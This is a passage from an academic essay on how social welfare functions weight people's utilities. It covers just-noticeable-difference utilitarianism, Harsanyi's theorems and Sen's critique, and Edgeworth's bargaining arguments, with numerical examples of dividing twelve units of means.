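The main step of the proof considers one person at a time. Suppose A's utility rises by exactly one threshold and nobody else's bundle changes. A doesn't notice, so society cannot prefer the change, and W rises by at most δ₀. If A's utility instead rises by slightly more than one threshold, A prefers the change, so society must prefer it too, and W rises by more than δ₀. The extra amount can be as small as we like and W has no jumps, so a rise of exactly one threshold must raise W by exactly δ₀.

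This is true wherever A starts and whatever other people have, and the same argument works for B. We can get from any point on the grid to any other by moving one person by one threshold at a time. Each step up adds δ₀ to W and each step down subtracts it. Everyone's steps therefore count equally in W, and since A's utility contains u_A/δ_A steps, A's weight is proportional to 1/δ_A. It is surprising that a sum follows from Consistency, which does not assume that people's utilities are added.

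Suppose that A and B again have twelve units of means to share, and that we record both of their utilities as ln y. A's threshold is 0.01 and B's is 0.02, so A notices a rise of about 1% in means and B notices a rise of about 2%. If society's threshold is 1, A's weight is 1/0.01 = 100 and B's is 1/0.02 = 50. The weighted sum is then largest when A gets eight units and B gets four. Counting steps up from one unit of means each gives the same answer:

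| Division between A and B | A's noticeable steps | B's noticeable steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 179 | 90 | 269 |
| 8 and 4 | 208 | 69 | 277 |

The numbers 100 and 50 could be either capacities or welfare weights. If every noticeable step contains the same amount of happiness, A's happiness is 100 ln y and B's is 50 ln y. A then has twice B's capacity, and both have a welfare weight of 1. But if ln y already measures their happiness, A and B are equally happy with the same means, and A is just better at noticing differences. Then 100 and 50 are welfare weights, and the eight-and-four division lowers total happiness from 3.58 to 3.47. A and B would make the same choices in both cases, so we can't tell from their choices which case we are in.

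### Noticing more and enjoying more

Argenziano and Gilboa support their rule with an example about parking. Jim uses a wheelchair, his colleague Bob can walk, and there is one reserved space beside their building. If Bob parked elsewhere and had to climb two stairs, he would not notice the difference, but Jim would. Most people would give the space to Jim, and the rule gives the same result. But this agreement does not show that a noticeable difference contains the same amount of happiness for everyone. If parking elsewhere would make Jim worse off by twenty noticeable differences and Bob by one, Jim should get the space unless each of Bob's contains more than twenty times as much happiness as each of Jim's.

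Argenziano and Gilboa's wine example is a harder case for the rule. Two people share two bottles, one exquisite and one ordinary. A connoisseur notices many differences between the wines and a layperson notices few, so the rule gives the connoisseur the better bottle. Argenziano and Gilboa admit that most people find such results "counter-intuitive if not blatantly outrageous". They think people object because the layperson could learn to appreciate good wine, and because the connoisseur may have learned by being rich enough to drink it.

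To allow for learning, they add a second period in which people's sensitivity depends on how much good wine they drank in the first. Suppose the connoisseur's sensitivity stays at 2, while the layperson's starts at 1 and could eventually reach 3. By their formula, the layperson's sensitivity is 2.26 after one unit of good wine, which is higher than the connoisseur's. It can therefore be worth giving the layperson some of the good wine now. Pigou similarly thought that a lasting transfer would raise the capacities of the poor. This reply helps only people who can learn, so someone who had permanently lost their sense of smell would never get the good wine.

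The connoisseur also may not enjoy the wine more. A professional taster can rank dozens of wines and take little pleasure in any of them, while a layperson may be delighted with either bottle.

Research on the senses gives another reason to doubt that noticeable steps are equal. If they were, the strength of a sensation would rise with the logarithm of the stimulus, as Fechner thought. But Argenziano and Gilboa mention in their draft that psychologists now consider a power law, proposed by Stevens, a better description of how strong sensations seem, although Weber's law still describes fairly well what people can tell apart. If, for example, the strength of a sensation is the square root of the stimulus, it goes from 1 to 2 as the stimulus goes from 1 to 4, and from 2 to 4 as the stimulus goes from 4 to 16. By Weber's law, both changes contain the same number of noticeable steps, but the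 second feels twice as large. So if the power law is right, steps differ in size even for one person, and Edgeworth was wrong to think that a larger step must contain two smaller ones. This evidence is about the senses, not happiness, but Edgeworth took his method from research on the senses.

The 75% standard is also a convention, and changing it can change the shares. Suppose we require people to detect a change 90% of the time instead, and A's threshold rises from 0.01 to 0.02 and B's from 0.02 to 0.03. The weights become 50 and 33, and the best division is 7.2 units for A and 4.8 for B. The shares are the same under every standard only if the ratio between people's thresholds stays the same, which nothing guarantees.

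### Equal treatment in the axioms

Only one of Consistency's two requirements fixes the weights. The requirement that society respond to any change a person would notice lets us multiply anyone's weight by any number above 1. If we tripled A's weight to 300 and left B's at 50, for example, A would get 10.3 units and B 1.7. But society would then respond to improvements as small as just over a third of A's threshold, which A cannot notice. The other requirement forbids this, because it does not allow society to be more sensitive than A. Argenziano and Gilboa summarise the axiom as "one person, one jnd" and acknowledge that it implicitly treats different people's thresholds equally.

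Spencer's patrician could reject the second half without being indifferent to anybody's happiness. He could agree that society should follow each person's preferences when nobody else is affected, but argue that it should also care about improvements too small to notice, especially when they go to patricians. When Argenziano and Gilboa consider a society that has no threshold, they need a separate condition of anonymity, which makes society indifferent about which of two people gains one threshold. The patrician would reject that condition too, but it at least makes the equal treatment explicit.

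In *Bentham or Bergson?*, Ng (1975) had already derived the same sum from an axiom about majorities. If at least half of the people prefer x to y and nobody prefers y to x, then x is better for society. (Ng adds a small extra condition for an odd number of people.) The people who do not prefer x may be worse off under it, but by too little to notice. So society should accept a change that makes half of the people noticeably better off and the other half unnoticeably worse off. In the limit, if half gain exactly one threshold and half lose exactly one, social welfare stays the same.

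Ng uses this axiom to show that only the total matters. Suppose four people each have ten steps of happiness. If the first two gain a step and the last two lose one, they have 11, 11, 9 and 9. If the first and third then gain a step and the second and fourth lose one, they have 12, 10, 10 and 8. Neither change affects social welfare, so moving two steps from the fourth person to the first doesn't affect it either. The axiom applies to any half of the population, so the same is true for any two people.

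In a later comment, Ng points out that Argenziano and Gilboa's "weighted" utilitarianism and Ng's own "unweighted" utilitarianism are the same theory. Argenziano and Gilboa divide each person's utility by that person's threshold, while Ng chooses units that make every threshold equal to 1.

Argenziano and Gilboa disagree with Ng about which axiom is easier to accept. They object that Ng's axiom depends on the number of people, and so comes close to assuming the sum it is supposed to prove. They also object that it allows society to take a cent from someone who won't notice and give it to someone who will, which they think feels deceptive. Ng answers that this transfer increases the sum of utilities whichever axiom we use to derive the sum. Ng is right, so anyone who objects to the transfer should also object to maximizing the sum.

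Ng also shows that Consistency is plausible only if people care only about their own consumption and there are no public goods. If A enjoys living among prosperous neighbours, a change in B's bundle affects A even though A's bundle stays the same, so society should not simply follow B's preferences. Ng's solution is to hold other people's utility levels fixed instead of their bundles. The theorem then applies more widely, but we can no longer find the weights from people's choices about their own consumption alone. Even in the simpler case, Ng expects that ordinary market data would usually be too coarse and researchers would have to run experiments.

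Both axioms rely on the assumption that Edgeworth could not prove. Ng's axiom implies that a noticeable gain always outweighs an unnoticeable loss to the same number of people. But suppose that A's smallest noticeable step contains ten times as much happiness as B's. If A loses half a step and B gains one, A loses five times as much happiness as B gains, yet the axiom implies that the change is an improvement.

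If every noticeable step contains the same amount of happiness for everyone, then counting the steps equally simply adds up happiness, and the weights need no separate theory of justice. If the amounts differ, the rule gives extra weight to people who are good at noticing differences, and the aim of maximising happiness provides no reason for that.

### Giving everyone the same range

Other economists avoid comparing sensations. They scale each person's utility to run from 0 for that person's worst option to 1 for the best, then add up the results. This rule is called relative utilitarianism, and Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived it from axioms in 1999. They infer the utilities from people's choices between lotteries. Someone whose utility is ln y is indifferent between three units of means for certain and an even chance of one unit or nine, and so is someone whose utility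 is 2 ln y. Choices between lotteries therefore reveal the shape of a person's utility curve but not its unit, so the scaling has to set the unit.

Suppose that A has twice B's capacity for happiness, that both people's choices between lotteries fit a logarithmic utility function, and that each is guaranteed one of the twelve units. A's happiness can then range from 0 to 4.80 and B's from 0 to 2.40. Relative utilitarianism scales both ranges to the same length, which makes the two utility curves identical, so the best division is six units each. If A's greater capacity is real, this scaling gives A's happiness half the weight of B's and leaves total happiness 0.17 below its maximum. Someone who thinks there is no fact about whose capacity is greater will not count this as a loss.

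Uzi Segal's 2000 paper *Let's Agree that All Dictatorships Are Equally Bad* derives a similar rule for dividing a fixed stock of goods. Its central idea is that society should be indifferent about who gets everything. In the example, giving A eleven units and B one would be as good as giving B eleven and A one. But a utilitarian who believed that A has twice B's capacity would prefer the first division, because it produces 4.80 units of happiness and the second produces 2.40. Segal's idea is attractive as a rule of fairness between people with equal claims to the goods, but it does not follow from the aim of maximising happiness.

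Scaling by range also makes the weights depend on the list of options. Suppose we add an option that leaves A with one unit and B with one eleventh of a unit, and destroys the rest. Nobody would choose it, but it lowers B's worst utility from 0 to −2.40 and doubles B's range. B's scaled utilities therefore rise half as fast, and the best division changes from six units each to eight for A and four for B. Arrow called this kind of rule "extremely unsatisfactory" because such options can change its results. Dhillon and Mertens avoid the problem by assuming that the list already includes the best and worst that could happen to each person, but somebody still has to decide which outcomes are possible.

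*Quantifying Inefficiency* solves this problem by measuring each person's range only along the utility frontier, so the wasteful option, which is not on the frontier, has no effect. The paper proves that six axioms determine each outcome's inefficiency from people's preferences alone, up to a single overall unit. An outcome's inefficiency is the average scaled utility that people lose compared with the best outcome. When A and B are each guaranteed one unit, giving them six each has an inefficiency of 0, and giving A eight and B four has an inefficiency of about 0.025, even if A's greater capacity means that the unequal split produces more happiness.

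These weights are unique, but one of the axioms is anonymity, which means that it makes no difference who has which preferences. The frontier can also depend on earlier decisions about what people are owed. Suppose the law guarantees four units to A but only one to B, so that A's share can range from four to eleven and B's from one to eight. Scaling their utilities to these ranges gives A 8.1 units and B 3.9, although the guarantees would have allowed six each. Raising A's minimum narrowed the range of A's utility, so each further gain to A counts for more.

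### Units chosen for fairness

According to *Quantifying Inefficiency*, Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber give axioms for scaling people's utilities so that, at a poverty line, a little more consumption adds the same amount to everyone's utility. The best division of resources then depends on where the line is. Suppose that, before scaling, A's utility is ln y and B's is 2√y, where y is consumption. If the poverty line is one unit of consumption, the best division of twelve units is three for A and nine for B. If the line is four units, the best division is about 5.2 for A and 6.8 for B. Neither calculation uses any fact about how much happiness A and B feel, and choosing a poverty line is at least partly a decision about which needs matter most.

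Piacquadio (2017), in *A Fairness Justification of Utilitarianism*, makes fairness an explicit part of measuring well-being. His rule uses only people's rankings of the options, and compares people by how fair their shares of goods are. Society then maximises the sum of the resulting measures of well-being. Piacquadio calls this opportunity-equivalent utilitarianism. One of his axioms favours transfers from a richer person to a poorer one when both have the same preferences. If A has eight units of means, B has four, and both simply prefer more to less, their preferences are the same. Moving a unit from A to B is then an improvement, even if A has twice B's capacity for happiness. The best division is again six each, because the axiom rules out eight and four before anyone adds up well-being.

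## Harsanyi's theorems and the weights they leave open

Unlike Piacquadio, who put fairness into the measurement of well-being, the economist John Harsanyi hoped to reach utilitarianism without relying on fairness. In two papers, from 1953 and 1955, he argued that anyone who is rational about risk and respects what people unanimously want must add up people's utilities. Both arguments lead to a sum, but each person's weight in that sum has to come from outside the arguments.

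### Utilities from lotteries

Harsanyi relied on expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. A lottery's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome counted in proportion to its probability. A rational person chooses the lottery with the highest expected utility.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to find these utilities from a person's preferences. Suppose B's worst outcome scores 0 and B's best scores 1. If B is indifferent between a week's holiday and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the holiday scores 0.7. The method works if B's preferences satisfy a few axioms. One is that if B prefers one lottery to another, B still prefers it when we mix both with the same chance of the same third outcome. The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, like the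 fixed points on a thermometer, so we can use the method to compare B's gains with each other but not with A's.

### The aggregation theorem

In the 1955 theorem, every member of society maximises expected utility, and so does society itself when it ranks lotteries over social outcomes. One further condition connects them. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* describes the condition Harsanyi used as an indifference version of respect for unanimity: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society must be indifferent too. It follows that

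W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b,

where b is a constant that does not affect the ranking. At this stage some weights may be negative. A society that maximised 2u_A − u_B would meet the condition while treating B's gains as losses. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, use a stronger condition that makes every weight positive. Society must also prefer one lottery to another if somebody prefers it and everybody finds it at least as good.

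The proof can be pictured geometrically. Each lottery is a point on a floor, with A's expected utility measured in one direction and B's in the other, and society's expected utility is the height above that point. If two lotteries share a point, A and B are both indifferent between them, so society must be too, and the lotteries have the same height. A coin toss between two lotteries at different points is itself a lottery, and its point is halfway between theirs. Its height is also halfway between theirs, because society maximises expected utility too. Other odds give the other points between them, so the heights above any straight line on the floor also form a straight line. The heights therefore form a flat plane, and its slopes in the two directions are the weights on A and B.

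The theorem excludes some views about distribution. Suppose society can either give A and B two units of utility each or toss a coin to decide which of them gets four units and which gets none. A and B both expect two units either way, so they are indifferent, and society must be too. A society that ranks outcomes by adding up the square roots of people's utilities breaks this rule. The sum is 2 whichever way the coin lands and 2.83 for the even division, so that society prefers the even division.

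A society that gives A a weight of 2 and B a weight of 1 obeys the rule. The coin toss scores 8 if A wins and 4 if B wins, which averages 6, and the even division also scores 6. Weights of 11 and 1 obey it too, since the toss averages 24 and the even division scores 24. So Harsanyi's premises support Bentham's proportionality without his anonymity. They rule out extra concern for whoever has less utility, but they allow any amount of favouritism towards particular people.

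The premises also rule out preferring a lottery because it is fairer. If A and B would enjoy a concert ticket equally, a society that gives them equal weight is indifferent about who gets it. Expected utility theory then requires it to be indifferent between handing the ticket to A and tossing a coin for it. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is better because it gives B a chance. Anyone who agrees with Diamond has to reject the premise that society maximises expected utility, so that premise is not neutral about what people are owed.

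### What the weights depend on

Under the theorem, the weights still depend just as much on the units used to measure each person's utility. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, notes that multiplying a person's utility by any positive number divides that person's weight by the same number, so multiplying A's utility by 10 would cut A's weight from 2 to 0.2.

We can also choose A's unit so that A's weight becomes 1. Greaves (2016), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, therefore states the theorem without weights, as a sum of suitably chosen utility functions. So Spencer's patrician could double his own utility figures and present his double weight as equal treatment.

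Sometimes the weights do not affect the ranking. If A and B have identical preferences about clean air, every pair of positive weights ranks the options the same way. Weights matter when people's interests diverge, and people also disagree about the weights in those cases. Fleurbaey and Mongin state the condition for the weights to be unique once the utility scales are fixed: no person's utility can be a weighted sum of the others' utilities plus a constant.

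Broome uses the dependence on units to compare benefits between people. As the philosopher Jake Nebel describes this view, we compare the size of different people's benefits in judging how much those benefits count against each other. Everyone's weight is then 1, because a benefit that counts for more is by definition a larger benefit. But the patrician can still favor himself. If he judges that his dinner matters more than a plebeian's, he has also judged that he gains more from it, and no separate fact about the two dinners could show that he has counted himself twice. Equal weights of this kind are compatible with any division on the utility frontier.

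### Premises that would make the weights equal

Equal weights have real content only if everyone's utility is measured in a common unit, which is a premise about measurement. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the example of a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, which most of us would want to give to the friend who would enjoy it most. He supposed that psychological laws determine how much utility a person gets from given resources, depending on the person's genes, education and experience. If we knew these laws, one formula would give everybody's utility in the same unit. We know little about them, so we have to use rough estimates. Harsanyi expected these to be significantly wrong now and then, especially for people from very different backgrounds, but he did not think that made them meaningless.

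Harsanyi's formula allows Edgeworth's conclusion. If A's characteristics give A twice as much utility as B from the same means, A gets eight of the twelve units under the formula, even with equal welfare weights.

Measuring utilities in a common unit does not make their weights equal, because we could still rank outcomes by 2u_A + u_B. The premise usually added to get equal weights is anonymity. Blackorby and colleagues classify it as an ethical axiom, separate from assumptions about what utility information is meaningful. They prove a version of Harsanyi's theorem in which anonymity and respect for unanimous strict preference lead to the unweighted sum.

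This version has to cover many possible sets of utilities at once. Harsanyi's original theorem concerns one society with one set of tastes, and it would let A's weight change whenever A's tastes did. Mongin (1994) had already proved an analogue of the theorem for a rule that ranks outcomes for every possible list of utility functions. If A and B exchange utility functions under such a rule, anonymity requires society's ranking to stay the same, so their weights have to be equal.

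Someone who wants the greatest amount of happiness has already accepted anonymity. But Harsanyi's 1955 premises are about risk and unanimity, so the patrician can accept them all without giving up his double weight.

### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi's 1953 argument does lead to equal weights. He imagined an observer who chooses between social arrangements while having an equal chance of being each person in them. The observer imagines having each person's preferences as well as their resources, and must also compare being one person with being another, which provides a common unit of utility. An observer who maximises expected utility then ranks arrangements by average utility, which gives the same ranking as the sum when the population is fixed.

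With unequal chances, the observer would maximise a weighted sum in which each person's weight is the probability of being that person. The division of twelve units between A and B then depends on these probabilities as well as on capacities:

| Chance of being A | Chance of being B | Capacity of A and B | Division the observer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 and 1 | 6 and 6 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 and 1 | 8 and 4 |
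| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 and 1 | 8 and 4 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 and 1 | 6 and 6 |

Harsanyi's equal weights come from giving the observer an equal chance of being each person, and that is an ethical judgement. According to Greaves, Harsanyi held that the moral point of view gives equal and positive weight to each person's interests, and that an observer with equal chances has this point of view. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes him as saying that rational impersonal preferences yield the average of everyone's utilities "without any additional ethical postulates", but the word "impersonal" already includes that judgement.

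No fact about the world sets the chances of being A or B at one half each, because nobody became A or B by lottery. We could draw a name at random from the census, but we could also draw an estate from the land register, and a landowner with ten estates would then have ten chances. We prefer the census because we think each person should count once, regardless of how many estates they own.

The observer's ignorance does not determine the weights either. The observer may know everything about A and B except which of the two the observer will be, and we withhold that fact to prevent favouritism. Rawls also asked what people would choose without knowing who they were, but he refused to let them rely on probabilities of being each person. John Weymark, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991), describes both of Harsanyi's theorems as axiomatisations of "weighted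 utilitarian" rules.

### Whether the sums measure well-being

Amartya Sen objected that the theorems may not be about well-being. The utilities in them come from people's choices between lotteries, which depend on how cautious people are as well as on how happy the outcomes would make them. In 1977 Sen wrote that Harsanyi's theorem yields "only linearity".

Suppose that we can measure A's and B's happiness directly, perhaps in Edgeworth's noticeable steps. Both people are cautious, and each prefers the lottery with the highest expected square root of their happiness. Under Harsanyi's theorem, society should then add up the square roots. It therefore prefers two units of happiness each to three for A and one for B, although the total is the same. This preference meets all of Harsanyi's conditions. So the theorem may require extra concern for people who have less happiness, even though it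 rules out extra concern for people who have less utility.

Weymark added that even the sum is partly a matter of notation. If A's and B's utilities are the logarithms of their shares, society can rank divisions of the twelve units by adding the logarithms or by multiplying the shares, as in Fechner's puzzle. Both methods give the same ranking, so Weymark thought that "no significance should be attached to the linearity or non-linearity" of the formula. We write it as a sum because we have chosen to use expected utilities.

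Harsanyi replied that using these utilities to choose policies while refusing to call them welfare, as Sen wanted to do, was a "cumbersome camouflage operation". But this does not answer Sen. A society that maximises the sum of the square roots of happiness is not maximising total happiness in disguise, because it will sometimes accept a lower total for a more equal distribution. The economist John Roemer put the criticism bluntly in a 2008 chapter titled *Harsanyi's impartial observer is not a utilitarian*. Greaves quotes his verdict that Harsanyi confused "a mathematical sum" of these utilities with "the substantive view of utilitarianism".

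Greaves defends Harsanyi by denying that earlier utilitarians had a precise view that his could be confused with. Before thermometers, people could say that one day was warmer than another, but not whether the step from cold to mild was larger than the step from mild to hot. Greaves thinks early utilitarians were in a similar position with words such as "well-being". They could rank outcomes for a person, but their words did not determine the relative sizes of the differences between those outcomes. Harsanyi proposed a scale that did, and then asked whether utilitarianism was true on that scale. On this view, his dispute with Sen is about what words such as "well-being" mean.

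This defence fits Bentham better than Edgeworth. Bentham wrote of summing numbers that express how good an act is for each person, but did not say how to find them. Edgeworth named a unit, the just-noticeable increment of pleasure, and it is unclear whether people's choices between lotteries follow it. Weymark was not persuaded by a related defence either. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), he accepted that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he did not think it gave Harsanyi's interpretation adequate normative support.

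Fleurbaey and Mongin take Sen's objection more literally. They start with a classical utilitarian who already has a measure of happiness and ranks riskless outcomes by total happiness. They then assume that this utilitarian can extend the ranking to lotteries while obeying Harsanyi's conditions. Two sums now represent the ranking of riskless outcomes, one of happiness and the other, by Harsanyi's theorem, of weighted lottery utilities. They prove that, if people's interests are diverse enough, the two sums can give the same ranking only if each person's lottery utility rises in a straight line with that person's happiness, which means that the lottery utilities do measure happiness.

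The assumption about extending the ranking is strong. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the cautious A and B gets four units of happiness and which gets none. The average of √4 and √0 is 1, so each of them is indifferent between the toss and one unit for certain. Unanimity then requires society to be indifferent between the toss and one unit each. But the toss always produces four units in total and the certain outcome produces two, so a classical utilitarian prefers the toss. With people like these, nobody can add up happiness and also respect unanimous attitudes to lotteries. Fleurbaey and Mongin recognise that someone might reject unanimity in risky cases, which would block their argument.

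Even if these replies to Sen succeed, they do not determine the weights. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most weighted utilitarianism but does not pursue the point. Fleurbaey and Mongin call the possibility of unequal weights "a weakness from the perspective of utilitarianism", but they consider measurement the decisive step. The weights matter at least as much as measurement for the distribution of means, since weights of 11 and 1 would give A eleven of the twelve units.

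### When caution affects how much people count

Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, keeps Sen's separate measure of welfare and asks what follows if society also respects people's attitudes to risk. In Cibinel's example supporting the separate measure, you care only about how well off somebody is, and you know that they are in pain. You would rather learn that they are in less pain, whatever their attitude to risk. If lottery utilities measured welfare, you should sometimes be indifferent between learning that a cautious person is in less pain and learning that a bold person is in more pain, which seems wrong.

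In Cibinel's central case, one policy gives ten units of welfare to one of two people and none to the other, with each equally likely to get the ten. Another policy gives five units to each for certain. If both people like risk, they prefer the first policy, so respecting their choice makes it socially better. But a policy cannot be better unless at least one of its possible outcomes is better. Since it should not matter who gets the ten units, ten and nothing must be better than five each. If both people are cautious, the same reasoning makes five each better than ten and nothing. The amounts of welfare are the same in both cases, so something other than welfare must affect how good the outcomes are.

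Cibinel calls one response the Risk-Priority View. It ranks outcomes by adding up numbers that represent each person's attitude to risk, so those attitudes affect how much people's welfare counts even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose A is neutral about risk, and each unit of A's welfare counts as one. B is cautious, and B's 2, 5 and 10 units of welfare count as 3, 5 and 8. If only one of them can receive a benefit, 10 units should go to A and 2 units should go to B, while 5 units could go to either.

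The unequal treatment under this view does not depend on A or B deserving more, but the aim of maximising welfare does not support it either. The view also leaves the scale of each person's numbers open, because many sets of numbers represent the same attitude to risk. If we double all of B's numbers, they become 6, 10 and 16, and B should get the benefit every time. The only constraint is that people with identical attitudes must have the same numbers.

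Cibinel also considers a rule that evaluates outcomes only by whether people unanimously preferred the policy that led to them. If a gamble that everyone preferred fails, this rule could rank the resulting disaster for everyone above an outcome in which everyone does well. Cibinel proves that any theory that respects unanimous choices and keeps its rankings of policies and outcomes consistent has at least one of two problems. Either attitudes to risk affect who should benefit in cases without risk, or two outcomes can differ in value even when each person has exactly the same welfare in both.

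A utilitarian who can measure happiness independently has the simpler option of not deferring to unanimous preferences about lotteries. Ten units of happiness for one person and none for another is then exactly as good as five each, however cautious people are, and every welfare weight can stay at 1. But this gives up the premise in Harsanyi's theorem that connects social preferences to individual ones, so the utilitarian needs another argument for adding up happiness.

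### Near-unanimity and whole populations

Real governments sometimes choose things that nobody prefers. Nascimento asks how much of Harsanyi's conclusion holds if society respects unanimity only approximately. Suppose society's utility runs from 0 to 100 and, when everyone finds x at least as good as y, society may rank y above x by at most four points. Nascimento proves that some weighted sum with no negative weights then comes within two points of society's utility for every option. The gap is at most half the permitted violation because we can adjust the constant b to centre the errors on zero.

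This makes the theorem more robust but the weights less definite. Suppose A's and B's utilities each run from 0 to 1, and society's utility is exactly 50u_A + 50u_B. Weights of 52 and 48, or 48 and 52, always give a total within two points of that. A society that strongly favors A, with weights of 90 and 10, could satisfy Nascimento's conditions just as well, because those weights respect unanimity perfectly.

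Economists who evaluate policies usually average utilities over a whole population, and they often cite Harsanyi in support. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* examines this practice using Lin Zhou's 1997 extension of the theorem to infinitely many people. Zhou's version adds the assumption that there are two lotteries that everyone ranks in the same order. Society's utility is then a weighted average of individual utilities, but the weights need not match the make-up of the population. If nine tenths of consumers drive small cars and one tenth drive large ones, the usual average gives the groups weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The theorem also permits weights of 0.5 and 0.5, which would count each driver of a large car nine times as much as each driver of a small one.

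The paper proposes averaging people's choices instead of their utilities. In its example of two groups and two options, nine tenths of one group and three tenths of the other would choose the first option. If the groups have equal weight, society chooses that option with a probability of 0.6. Tripling the second group's utilities reversed the utilitarian verdict, but it doesn't change this probability because everyone still makes the same choices. The paper derives this rule from a version of unanimity about how often people choose each option.

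The rule removes the problem of units but ignores how strongly anyone prefers an option. It still needs a weight for each group. With weights of two thirds and one third, society would choose the first option with a probability of 0.7, and the unanimity condition allows both that probability and 0.6.

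## Weights that come out of a bargain

Harsanyi's premises leave open how much each person counts. But people who bargain end up with one division, and if it lies on the utility frontier, there are weights for which it maximizes the weighted sum of utilities. Self-interest might therefore determine the weights. Edgeworth tried something like this in *Mathematical Psychics*, where he looked for "a more earthy passage" from self-interest to the practice of utilitarianism.

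### Contracts that self-interest cannot settle

Edgeworth counted any arrangement that people make by consent as a contract. In his example, Robinson Crusoe hires Friday, and they have to agree on the amount of work and the wages. From most starting points, some change in the terms would benefit them both. They stop when neither can gain unless the other loses. This is true of many combinations of work and wages, and Edgeworth called the line through them the contract curve. When each man's happiness is plotted instead, the curve is the part of the utility frontier where both do at least as well as they would with no contract. Crusoe wants to be at one end and Friday at the other, and they have no common self-interested reason to stop at any point in between.

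Competition narrows the range. Suppose there are two Crusoes and two Fridays, and the Fridays have pushed wages so high that the Crusoes hardly gain from hiring them. One Friday can then offer to work for both Crusoes on terms that suit all three better, leaving the other Friday without work. So the highest wages cannot last, and for the same reason neither can the lowest. The range shrinks as more people join both sides, until only one settlement remains in a perfect market. But Edgeworth expected trade unions and cooperative associations to make markets less perfect, and he saw the same indeterminacy in bargains "between nations, classes, sexes". He concluded that all these bargains needed a principle of arbitration.

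Edgeworth thought justice was too vague to provide one. George Holyoake, a leader of the cooperative movement, wanted workers to take a firm's net product and pay the manager a salary out of it. Edgeworth asked why this was more equitable than giving the workers an agreed fraction and the manager the rest. He also objected to an equal division of the product between an employer and a worker. The two make different sacrifices, so other terms might leave both better off, and they would then abandon the equal division.

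This is a good objection to rules that waste possible gains. But a principle of justice can also single out a point on the contract curve. "Make both parties equally happy" is as definite as "make the total as large as possible", and it needs the same kind of measurement. So Edgeworth had to explain why bargainers should prefer his own proposal, the greatest total.

### One frontier and three settlements

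Suppose that A and B have two units of means to divide, and neither gets anything unless they agree. A's happiness is 2√y and B's is √y, where y is each person's share. A therefore has twice B's capacity, as before, but the square root replaces the logarithm. A's share is u_A²/4 and B's is u_B², and the shares add up to two, so the frontier is

u_A²/4 + u_B² = 2.

The supporting weights at any point on it are proportional to u_A/2 for A and 2u_B for B, the rates at which the left-hand side rises with each person's happiness.

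| Settlement | Happiness of A and B | Total happiness | Means for A and B | Supporting weights for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total | 2.53 and 0.63 | 3.16 | 1.6 and 0.4 | 1 and 1 |
| Greatest product | 2 and 1 | 3 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Equal happiness | 1.26 and 1.26 | 2.53 | 0.4 and 1.6 | 1 and 4 |

Edgeworth thought that after many negotiations each party might feel it had about as good a chance of one settlement as of another, and that both might then exchange this gamble for the certainty of the greatest total happiness. If every division of the means is equally likely, A can expect 1.89 units of happiness from the gamble and B 0.94. B should therefore refuse the exchange, because the greatest total gives B only 0.63. Both would gain by exchanging the gamble for an equal split of the means.

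He also imagined that they might split the difference, and he thought the midpoint would probably be closer to the utilitarian settlement than the extremes are. Here the midpoint is an equal split, and in means it is further from the utilitarian settlement than A taking everything is. The utilitarian settlement gives A 1.6 units, which is 0.6 more than an equal split and 0.4 less than everything. The equal split does come closer in total happiness, which is 3, compared with 2.83 if A takes everything.

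His remaining reason is moral. He recommended the utilitarian settlement for its "moral peculiarities", which include satisfying the sense of justice and "utilitarian equity". In a footnote he explained that the implicit first principle is to equate units of pleasure "irrespective of persons". So the equal weights come from a moral principle the bargainers already accept, not from their self-interest.

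### Sympathy between the bargainers

In another footnote, Edgeworth supposed that the contractors care somewhat about each other. A then tries to maximise u_A + λu_B instead of u_A alone, and B tries to maximise u_B + μu_A. Edgeworth called λ and μ coefficients of effective sympathy.

If both coefficients are 0, A and B each want all the means, so they disagree about the whole frontier. If both are one half, A's favourite settlement is 2.74 for A and 0.34 for B, while B's favourite is 2 for A and 1 for B. They disagree only about the settlements between these two. Equal happiness is no longer a possible outcome, because even B would rather move from 1.26 each to 2 for A and 1 for B. If both coefficients are 1, A and B both want the greatest total, so they agree on the settlement. Edgeworth wrote that the contract curve then "narrows down to the utilitarian point".

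Baccini considers sympathy the solution to the problem of indeterminacy in *Mathematical Psychics*, since it explains how moderately selfish people could agree on the utilitarian settlement. But moderate sympathy only narrows the range of settlements in dispute. Sympathy also has to be mutual. If A's coefficient of sympathy is 1 and B's is 0, the range runs from the settlement with the greatest total utility to the one that gives B everything. A's sympathy rules out only the settlements that are better for A than the one with the greatest total.

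Unequal sympathies can also lead to waste if people act separately instead of signing a contract. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* shows that, on certain assumptions, separate agents reach the frontier only if they all maximise the same weighted sum. When both sympathy coefficients are one half, A gives A's happiness twice the weight of B's and B does the reverse, so they maximise different sums. When both are 1, the weights agree, but only because A and B have each become utilitarians. In that case the argument explains how utilitarians would settle a dispute, but not why self-interested people should count everyone equally.

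### Contracts that the strong will accept

In *The Hedonical Calculus*, Edgeworth had given power a larger role in politics. He wrote that a political contract should be clear and fixed, and that "the naturally more powerful class" should have no reason to expect better from a different one. He thought simple equality was the clearest basis for such a contract, while exact utilitarianism, which might favour an aristocracy, would best satisfy the powerful.

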